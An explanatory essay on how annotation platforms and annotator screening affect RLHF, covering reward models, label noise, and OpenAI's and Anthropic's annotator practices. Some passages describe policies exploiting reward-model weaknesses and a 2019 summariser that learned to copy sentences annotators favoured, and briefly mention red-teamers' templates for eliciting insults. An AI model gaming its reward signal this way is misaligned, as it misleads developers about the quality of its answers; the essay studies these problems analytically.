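# How annotation platforms and annotator selection affect human feedback for RLHF

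## How people's judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is harmful. The people who judge the answers are called annotators, though some papers call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Developers usually find them through an annotation platform, which recruits, pays and manages them. Developers often test annotators before giving them much work.

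The annotation platform and the test used to select annotators determine whose judgements the model learns from, so they could change how the finished model behaves. It is hard to say how much, because few researchers have varied the platform or the test and then trained a model on each version of the data. Most of the evidence covers only one step of the process: how annotators affect the labels, how the labels affect the model that scores answers, or how those scores affect the chatbot.

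### From one label to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, use as an example one pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of several models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking (answer A). Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma (answer B). The annotator preferred answer A.

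A preference label records only that the annotator preferred response A to response B on this prompt. If A is correct but also longer and more cautious than B, the label is the same whichever of these qualities led the annotator to choose it.

Developers next train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They often build it from a pretrained language model by swapping its output layer for one that produces a single number. To fit the scores to the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

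P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks A. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2.2 higher than B, it is 90%.

Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(r_A − r_B), using the natural logarithm, and training lowers the total. The penalty for the South African label is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.11 when A's score is 2.2 higher. If this were the only label, training would keep widening the gap. If nine annotators in ten chose A and one chose B, the total would be lowest at a gap of 2.2, because the penalty for the B labels grows as the gap widens. When a pair has only one label, this averaging has to happen across similar pairs. Adding 5 to both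 scores changes no probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists two of the formula's assumptions, that what people want can be expressed as a numerical reward and that a neural network can approximate that reward. Lambert doubts the first in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. People's preferences change while they are labelling and depend on how a question is framed. They can also be circular, and no set of scores fits an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

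In the last step the reward model trains the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Training past the point where a higher score still means an answer that people prefer is over-optimisation.

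The exact solution to this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give A and B, and A's reward is 2.2 higher, the trained policy gives A nine times as often as B when τ = 1 and 81 times as often when τ = 0.5. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows how a majority preference among annotators can become a near-certainty in the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labels through the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it depends on the labels in the same way.

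### Where the annotators come from

Developers can collect feedback through an open marketplace, a vetted research panel, a freelance site or a managed vendor, or from their own staff or users. They can also combine these sources, as Anthropic did with Mechanical Turk and Upwork for its 2022 assistant.

Anyone who registers on an open marketplace can pick up tasks. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that it paid a few cents at a time. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe an automated identity check, linked to tax details, that typically took a few minutes. Customers had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, and a worker who disagreed could write to them through a form. Amazon gave a "Masters" qualification to the workers its statistical models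 ranked highest, using approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of tasks. The qualification is evidence that a worker satisfied earlier customers, but only indirect evidence that they can tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

A research panel such as Prolific restricts who can join. By the company's own figures, in its *Methodological Justification Pack*, Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about 7% get in. Entrants show a government document and a live video selfie, and face surprise re-checks later. These checks establish that a participant is a real person and screen out people who rush or rely on AI, but they also do not test skill at comparing model answers. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets minimum pay of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific adds a platform fee of a third for academics and about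 43% for companies. Researchers contact participants through pseudonymous IDs and, under Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers*, may not normally ask for names or email addresses.

Pay also affects who takes part. Guidance from Prolific cites research finding that people have a minimum rate they will accept, which varies with attention span and demographics. A study that pays badly therefore recruits a narrower range of people from the panel.

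On a freelance site, a client picks individuals, agrees on a rate with them and can message them directly, which makes it easier to explain a task and keep the people who do it well. Upwork may ask freelancers for a government ID, a photo or short video call to check against the ID, a code sent to their phone, or proof of location for some jobs.

Managed vendors recruit and supervise annotators and deliver finished data. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of job adverts, found on 4 December 2026 that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying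 one for the same kind of work. The ratio reached 12.5 in law, medicine and finance.

Annotators can have almost no contact with the researchers who use their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work with the vendor Mercor. An AI program interviewed her, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started. One worker's account cannot represent the whole industry, but it shows that a vendor may check annotators' identities thoroughly and still tell them very little about what their judgements are for.

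Developers can also hire annotators directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook for Lambert's course, mentions this as the alternative to using a data company. An employer knows who its annotators are and can correct a misunderstanding the same day, but salaries limit how many it can keep.

A product's users cost nothing to recruit as annotators. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that these choices are used to train a reward model. Other products collect a thumbs up or down. Nobody pays or trains these users, or checks who they are beyond their account, and researchers seldom speak to them, but they are judging answers to their own questions.

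### What agreement reveals about accuracy

To find out whether such differences reach the labels, researchers need a measure of label quality. The usual one is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and some reference, give the same label. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so many papers report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

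kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two annotators agree on 63% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.26. The correction for chance matters more when one label dominates. Two annotators who each mark 90% of replies as harmless would agree on 82% by chance, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

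Agreement is not accuracy, but under some assumptions one gives the other. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. On a two-way choice they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

which gives p ≈ 0.755. (The equation has a second solution, 0.245, and one has to assume that annotators do better than chance to discard it.) Two people who agree on only 63% of pairs may thus each be right about 75.5% of the time. Collecting more labels per pair then helps: a majority of three is right when all three are, or exactly two, which happens with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 85%. A majority of five reaches about 90%.

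These figures assume that annotators are equally accurate and that all pairs are equally hard. An annotator who is right 95% of the time, paired with one who is right 64% of the time, also produces 63% agreement, and a developer can't tell from that rate which annotator is more accurate. Pairs also vary in difficulty. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychology to simulate annotators who err more often when two answers are close in quality. In an extreme version, 26% of pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other 74%. Agreement is again 63%, but each annotator is right on only 63% of pairs, and a majority vote of three annotators is no more accurate.

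The assumption that annotators make errors independently may be the one most likely to mislead. If annotators always choose the longer answer, they agree with one another every time. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, each annotator is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote is no more accurate.

The calculation's most important assumption is that a correct answer exists. That holds when annotators are asked who the president of South Africa is, but it may not when they are asked which of two poems is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Agreement rates and kappa suit the first role and evidence about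 facts, because in both cases annotators are converging on a standard. If the aim is to learn what a population thinks, or to let it decide, disagreement can be part of the answer, and a developer who removes annotators for dissenting removes some of what they set out to measure. Majority votes also discard this disagreement. A yes or no may be enough for an objective fact, but Coyne argues that for a community standard the reward model should receive the share of people on each side.

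### Random and systematic error

When one answer is better than another, it matters whether annotators' mistakes are random or systematic. Random errors, such as a misclick or a moment's inattention, favour no particular kind of answer, while systematic errors favour one kind, such as longer or more flattering answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

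Take random error first. Suppose a share ε of labels flips at random. A recorded label favours A either because the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred B and it flipped. Adding the two gives the observed preference:

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(r_A − r_B)

An annotator who is right 75.5% of the time is wrong on about a quarter of pairs, so let ε = 0.25. A true preference of 90% for A then appears as 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70%, and a true 60% appears as 55%. Every preference moves towards 50% but none crosses it, so the order of the answers stays the same. However, a reward model fitted to the 70% figure puts A ahead by only 0.85 instead of 2.2. The observed preference cannot exceed 75%, however good A is.

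One remedy is to collect more labels. At ε = 0.25, recovering the true preference to a given precision takes at least four times as many labels as with clean data, which is expensive but possible. The other is to correct the training loss for a known error rate, using a formula given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The formula subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the divisor is zero. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%, which would mean agreement rates of roughly 68% to 90% under the assumptions of the agreement calculation. Agreement of 63% would be below that range.

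The Bradley-Terry model expects people to pick the lower-scoring answer sometimes, especially when scores are close, so some contrary labels are not mistakes. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the formula contradicted the noiseless ordering. The scaling trend being tested persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more samples. Similarly, a reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) remained competitive with 25% random label noise deliberately added.

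Collecting more labels from the same annotators does not correct systematic error. Suppose 70% of careful judges would prefer a short correct answer A to a long wrong answer B, a score gap of 0.85 points, but the annotators add 1.5 points to B for its length. The share preferring A falls to σ(0.85 − 1.5), or 34%, so B now ranks above A. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about five percentage points to half a point, but the estimate stays around 34%.

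This difference also affects the policy. If random flips have shrunk a gap from 2.2 to 0.85, a developer can restore the original nine-to-one preference for A by lowering τ to about 0.39, though this also magnifies every other fault in the scores. No value of τ corrects a reversed pair, and optimising the policy harder makes it give the worse answer more often. Lambert similarly warns that, in practice, subtle biases pass from the data into the model and over-optimisation amplifies them.

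Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and systematic labelling errors in simulation. They flipped between 10% and 40% of labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the true preference and the one that ordinary DPO learned. With correct labels, the angle was about 0.15 in both designs. Random flips raised it to 0.38, and flips tied to the irrelevant feature raised it to 0.59. Random error can therefore do harm when data are finite, but systematic error did more at the same flip rates. The simulation tested how label errors affect the learned preference, using a simple linear model and no human annotators.

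The kind of error in a dataset depends partly on who is in the annotator pool. Suppose half the annotators add 1.5 points to their scores for long answers, and the other half add the same amount for short answers. For the pair above, 34% of the first group and 91% of the second choose A, so about 63% of all labels favour it. The labels rank the two answers correctly but understate the gap between them. Now suppose annotators must pass a qualification test before they get paid work, by labelling a set of items well enough, and the answer key happens to favour long answers. The test admits mostly the first group, so agreement between annotators rises, but the reward model learns to prefer B.

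## OpenAI's labelers, 2019 to 2022: from copied summaries to screened contractors

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three papers in which it trained language models on human preferences and described the annotators who supplied them, whom the papers call labelers. Jeffrey Wu and Paul Christiano worked on all three. After the first paper, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the labelers had judged something other than what the researchers wanted. The company then changed how it recruited, trained and supervised labelers, and by 2022 it was also testing candidates on sensitive material.

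### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, a language model that was small even by 2022 standards. In two tasks it continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in the other two it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The annotators came through Scale AI, a managed vendor. OpenAI sent Scale a text with four candidate outputs, and Scale returned an annotator's choice of the best one. The researchers explained the task through written instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves.

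The style tasks needed only about 5,000 comparisons. For summaries, training on 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers". The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

In tests on 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three annotators voting on each text, the copying model's summary beat the human-written reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A baseline that took the first three sentences beat the model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles. The researchers disagreed with their annotators and found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

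The instructions explain part of this. They told annotators to mark down a summary that included information not found in the text, and they did not mention copying. Before training, GPT-2 often added such information, and the researchers judged only 6 of its 30 summaries accurate on each dataset. They judged 26 of the copying model's 30 summaries accurate on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news. An annotator who followed the instructions carefully would therefore often have picked the copied sentence.

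That does not explain why annotators also preferred copied text to accurate reference summaries. The researchers' other explanation was that copied sentences are quicker to check. An annotator has to read and understand the source to check a paraphrase, but can easily spot a copied sentence. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

A few annotators using this shortcut could have had a large effect. If two in ten always choose a copied summary and the other eight have no preference, copied summaries win 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.405. In the exact solution to the training objective, this gap multiplies the odds of copying by e^(0.405/τ), or about 58 at τ = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news. Before training, GPT-2 copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries, and multiplying those odds by 58 raises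 the share to 84%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the researchers rescaled their scores and did not measure how many annotators used the shortcut.

Scale checked its annotators with gold questions, which were items with a trusted answer mixed into the ordinary work. A few trusted people labelled a large set of items, and those on which several of them agreed became the gold questions. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the trusted annotators had the same instructions, which did not penalise copying, so their answers may well have favoured it too. The gold questions also used outputs from the untrained model, so they looked less like the rest of the work as training went on.

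The problem was worse because OpenAI was collecting labels while the model trained and typically needed each answer within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's labels.

Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled 100 items from each of two tasks. On Reddit summaries, an annotator and a researcher picked the same output 38% of the time, two annotators 46% and two researchers 61%. With four options, chance agreement is 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but its appendix lists that figure for pairs of annotators.) On the cheerful-style task, by contrast, annotators agreed with each other less often (38%) than with researchers (44%).

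Annotators who shared a shortcut would agree with one another more than with the researchers, as in the Reddit result. Random error would look more like the cheerful-style result. This is only weak evidence, because the margins of error are as large as five points.

### Closer contact with annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried the Reddit task again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They attributed the earlier failure to a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality annotators had judged. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the earlier annotators often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average.

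This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, which weakened the incentive to rush. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of annotators before writing instructions for the rest.

New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers. It was already selecting annotators for agreement with its researchers in 2020, though on an uncontroversial task.

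The work also changed. Annotators wrote down how they understood each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they differed. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. OpenAI dismissed the lowest performers. It also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to find problems.

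Annotators now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, give or take two points, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, give or take four. The 2019 annotators had chosen among four summaries and these chose between two, so the raw rates are not comparable. Kappa, which corrects for chance, puts them on one scale:

| Reddit summaries | Agreement rate | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
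| 2019, annotator and researcher | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2019, two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 2020, annotator and researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020, two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with one another about as much in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Annotators' agreement rose from far below that level to roughly match it. The 77% figure covers only pairs of summaries from a single model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% across the whole training set.

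The remaining errors look mostly random, at least by the researchers' standard. Pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time. If annotators and researchers all made independent mistakes at the same rate, each person would be right on about 83% of comparisons, and a majority of three annotators would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. On the items with enough labels, the majority agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single annotator. This calculation cannot detect mistakes that annotators and researchers share.

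After raising agreement, the researchers tested whether stricter selection would improve the reward model. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. OpenAI had already dismissed its worst annotators, and removing labels also shrinks the dataset, so the result is weak evidence about an unscreened crowd. But it suggests that once annotators are reasonably good, a developer may lose more by discarding labels than it gains in consistency.

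*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared reward models trained on sets of 2,000 comparisons from the same data, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a range of agreement, or at random. Including a range of agreement made the reward models more accurate. The experiment selected comparisons rather than people, but it is another reason to doubt that the labels with the highest agreement make the best training set.

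### Preferences that remained

Even under closer supervision, the 2020 annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. Annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and about 65% after a correction for length.

The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than the people it learned from. When annotators had improved a summary by shortening it, other people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

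Like the annotators in 2019, the new annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, a preference that had worried the researchers. They gave the copied sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the references. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, an annotator had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable. Some of the disagreement in 2019 may therefore have come from unnoticed flaws in the references, in addition to any shortcuts the annotators took.

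### InstructGPT's screening test

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Some requests involved violence, sex or politics, so the researchers wanted annotators who could recognise harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using four criteria:

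| Criterion | What the researchers measured | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Agreement with the researchers on which prompts and answers could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% |
| Ranking answers | Agreement with the researchers on the overall quality of several answers to a customer's prompt | 75% |
| Writing answers to sensitive prompts | The researchers' average rating of the candidate's answers, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
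| Knowledge of different groups | The candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

The cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results. They included the last criterion because they wanted a team that could recognise offence across many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group.

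The 75% cut-off for ranking was demanding. In 2020 researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, so a typical researcher might have narrowly missed the cut-off if the new task was about as hard.

The annotators who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and this group produced no training data. Its members agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. The margin of error was about 1.5 points for each group, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

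The unscreened group may have agreed more often for reasons other than accuracy. Its members may have judged easier comparisons or shared a simple rule, as the 2019 annotators may have done. Screening for sensitivity to different groups might also have brought in people who notice different things. The paper does not show which explanation is correct, but its result means that high agreement within a group is not evidence that a screening test worked.

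### Would other annotators have preferred the same model?

The researchers recruited the unscreened group to test whether InstructGPT appealed only to the kind of people who had trained it. Screened annotators preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT models at about the same rate.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on the tastes of about 40 people. It is weaker evidence about annotator selection, because GPT-3 often failed to follow an instruction at all, and almost any group of annotators would notice that. Both groups also evaluated models that had learned from screened annotators, so the comparison doesn't show what a model would have learned from the unscreened group's labels.

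In another experiment, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four, and tested how well it predicted the fifth group's choices. They repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices by the people left out, compared with 72.4% for the people whose labels they were trained on. The drop of 2.8 points is small, and 69.6% is close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

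This is reassuring for developers concerned about staff turnover, since replacing some annotators with others who pass the same test should change the reward model only slightly. But the paper describes its training annotators as having passed the screening, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a developer changes the test or uses none. The experiment also tested only reward models. A difference of a few points between them could grow or disappear when a policy is trained on their scores, and the researchers did not train five policies to check.

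### How much credit selection deserves

OpenAI's models improved greatly over these three years, and so did its methods for finding and supervising annotators. Too much else changed to conclude that better annotators produced the better models.

Human feedback did not make the 2020 models copy wholesale. The overlap in word pairs between summary and source fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger model and rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one. But the 2020 models had first been trained to imitate human-written summaries, while the 2019 models that copied most had not. Ziegler and colleagues also tried this starting point in 2019, with annotators from the same vendor. The rate of whole-sentence copying was then 6% rather than 71% on Reddit posts, and 30% rather than 98% on news. A different starting model could therefore have prevented most of the copying without a change of annotators.

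The 2020 models were also larger, at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 774 million. Annotators compared two summaries at a time instead of four, working in batches on a new website. The researchers kept only Reddit posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). By 2022 the largest model had 175 billion parameters, and the task was no longer summarisation.

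In 2019, annotators preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit posts. A better language model cannot explain this reversal, because no trained model wrote either the copied text or the human-written summaries. Possible explanations include new annotators, instructions that now asked for concise summaries, and the removal of poor reference summaries.

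Together with the higher kappa, this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's new methods brought the labels closer to what the researchers wanted, but it does not separate the effect of choosing different people from the effects of training them, paying them by the hour or answering their questions. I expect that contact with the researchers and instructions account for much of the change, because nobody had told the 2019 annotators that copying was a fault. None of the three papers isolates selection, which would have required giving the same instructions to candidates who passed and failed the screening, then training a model on each group's labels.

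### The researchers' standard

Selecting people for agreement with researchers also determines what counts as a good label. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined their task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the annotators were extending the designers' judgement, and agreement with the designers is a sensible test for that purpose.

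The same researchers warned in 2020 that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave. They also wrote that members of the affected groups should help to define good behaviour and work as annotators. InstructGPT involved such a task, but two of its screening criteria measured agreement with researchers, including agreement on what counts as sensitive speech. A candidate who found a remark offensive when the researchers did not would have scored lower. The question about cultural groups may have compensated a little, but it relied on candidates' self-assessments. Anthropic chose not to filter its workers by agreement in 2022, while AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research project, again used a qualification test.

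Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. In one example they gave of how this could go wrong, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that it hedged like this partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the annotators were applying the researchers' standard too readily, and testing whether they agreed with the researchers would probably not catch the error.

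Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept this screening test for later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and prepare annotators, found no comparable information for GPT-4 or later work.

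## Anthropic's assistant of 2022: workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, chose annotators who wrote well, while OpenAI was choosing annotators who agreed with its researchers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they recruited annotators from Mechanical Turk and Upwork and measured the annotators' agreement with researchers only afterwards.

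Annotators chatted with one of Anthropic's models, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and asked for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a second version, called red-teaming, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

Annotators supplied prompts as well as labels. Anthropic trained the policy on 137,000 prompts from their conversations and another 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate good human ones. Dull or repetitive prompts would have weakened the training even if every label had been right.

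### Choosing people by how they write

The researchers first invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, kept those who wrote sophisticated, varied dialogues, and banned a few whose work was very poor. They also hired people on Upwork after a similarly light check. The resulting "select" group of about 30, roughly half from each platform, received the high-priority tasks.

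Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's answers. Writing was also easier to check than labels. A researcher can see from a conversation whether its author is making an effort, but checking a label means repeating the annotator's work of deciding which answer is better. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as good value for money as a smaller one that they had checked more carefully.

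The researchers found the usual checks a poor fit. Gold questions work best when many people label the same items, but here every conversation was different. The researchers also had annotators review one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the choice between two answers was harder. Selecting by agreement could have removed some of the annotators Anthropic most wanted to keep. The models also changed frequently, so scores from different weeks were hard to compare.

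Annotators' performance as reviewers agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks of how well the same people conducted conversations, which counts against the conjecture that good writers are also good judges. This evidence is weak because the reviewing scores were noisy, but it is the closest the paper comes to testing the conjecture. A proper test would have compared the labels of workers who passed the writing check with those of workers who failed it.

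### Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give more detail on the people who did the red-teaming. Together the two papers allow a rough comparison of the platforms:

| | Mechanical Turk | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Select annotators | About 15 | About 15 |
| Share of the select group's weekly comparisons | 80–85% | 15–20% |
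| Basis of pay | Per task | Per hour |
| Pay for red-teaming | $7.50–$9.50 for five conversations | $20 an hour |
| People who did red-teaming | 307 | 17 |

Since the select group had similar numbers of workers from each platform, a typical Mechanical Turk worker supplied four to six times as many labels as a typical Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues explain that the Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and that their pay rewarded quick conversations. Every comparison counted equally in training, so the fastest workers had the most influence on the reward model.

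Red-teamers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 for each set of five conversations. Those who completed two sets an hour made $15, then the minimum wage in California, and those who completed four made $30. Some red-teamers reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to the way Mechanical Turk pays.

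Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on platforms like Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They report this as their experience and give no separate quality figures for the two platforms. The effect of the platform is also hard to separate from the effect of the payment method. Anthropic removed one difference between the platforms by inviting its select Mechanical Turk workers to the Slack workspace where researchers answered questions every day.

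Ganguli and colleagues later used only Upwork workers to review transcripts of attacks on the models. The content could be upsetting, so they wanted a small group that could support one another and talk to the researchers. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated how far the attack had succeeded. Kappa between the reviewers and the attack's author was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Agreement on this question was not high despite hourly pay and close contact, but without a Mechanical Turk group for comparison, we can't tell whether they helped.

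The evidence for recruiting only Masters-qualified US workers is even weaker. Bai and colleagues tried the general and international Mechanical Turk population and judged the data considerably worse, but they relied on spot checks and say they did not study the question systematically. The restriction may have affected the assistant's behaviour. When someone asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it answered with US law and US public opinion, and the researchers thought this was probably because US-based annotators had trained it in English. The model's pretraining text could have had the same effect.

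### A reward model that outdid its annotators

Anthropic's researchers checked about 320 comparisons and agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of them. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, kappa would be about 0.26, compared with 0.54 for OpenAI's summaries in 2020.

The annotators may have been more careful than this suggests. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Open-ended conversation is also harder to judge than a short summary. Annotators were choosing between answers to their own questions, so they may have known better than a researcher what they wanted.

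The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though Anthropic had trained it on the annotators' labels. Averaging can produce this result, because random labeling errors narrow the gap between the model's scores for two answers without reversing it. If annotators pick the correct answer to a certain kind of question 63% of the time, a reward model fitted to many of their labels ranks that answer first every time.

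*Transcendence* (2024) demonstrates a similar effect in chess. A model trained on games by players below a certain rating could outplay those players. Selecting the model's most likely moves in effect took a majority vote among the players, which removed many of their individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

The agreement rates suggest that Anthropic's annotators shared some tastes. Suppose everyone's mistakes were independent, with researchers right on 80% of comparisons, annotators on 72% and the reward model on 75%. Researchers would then agree with annotators 63% of the time and with the model 65%, close to what Bai and colleagues found. But the model would agree with annotators only 61% of the time, and in the actual data it agreed with annotators more often than with researchers. If mistakes were independent,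 that could happen only if annotators were more accurate than researchers. It seems likelier that the model had also learned preferences that annotators shared and researchers did not.

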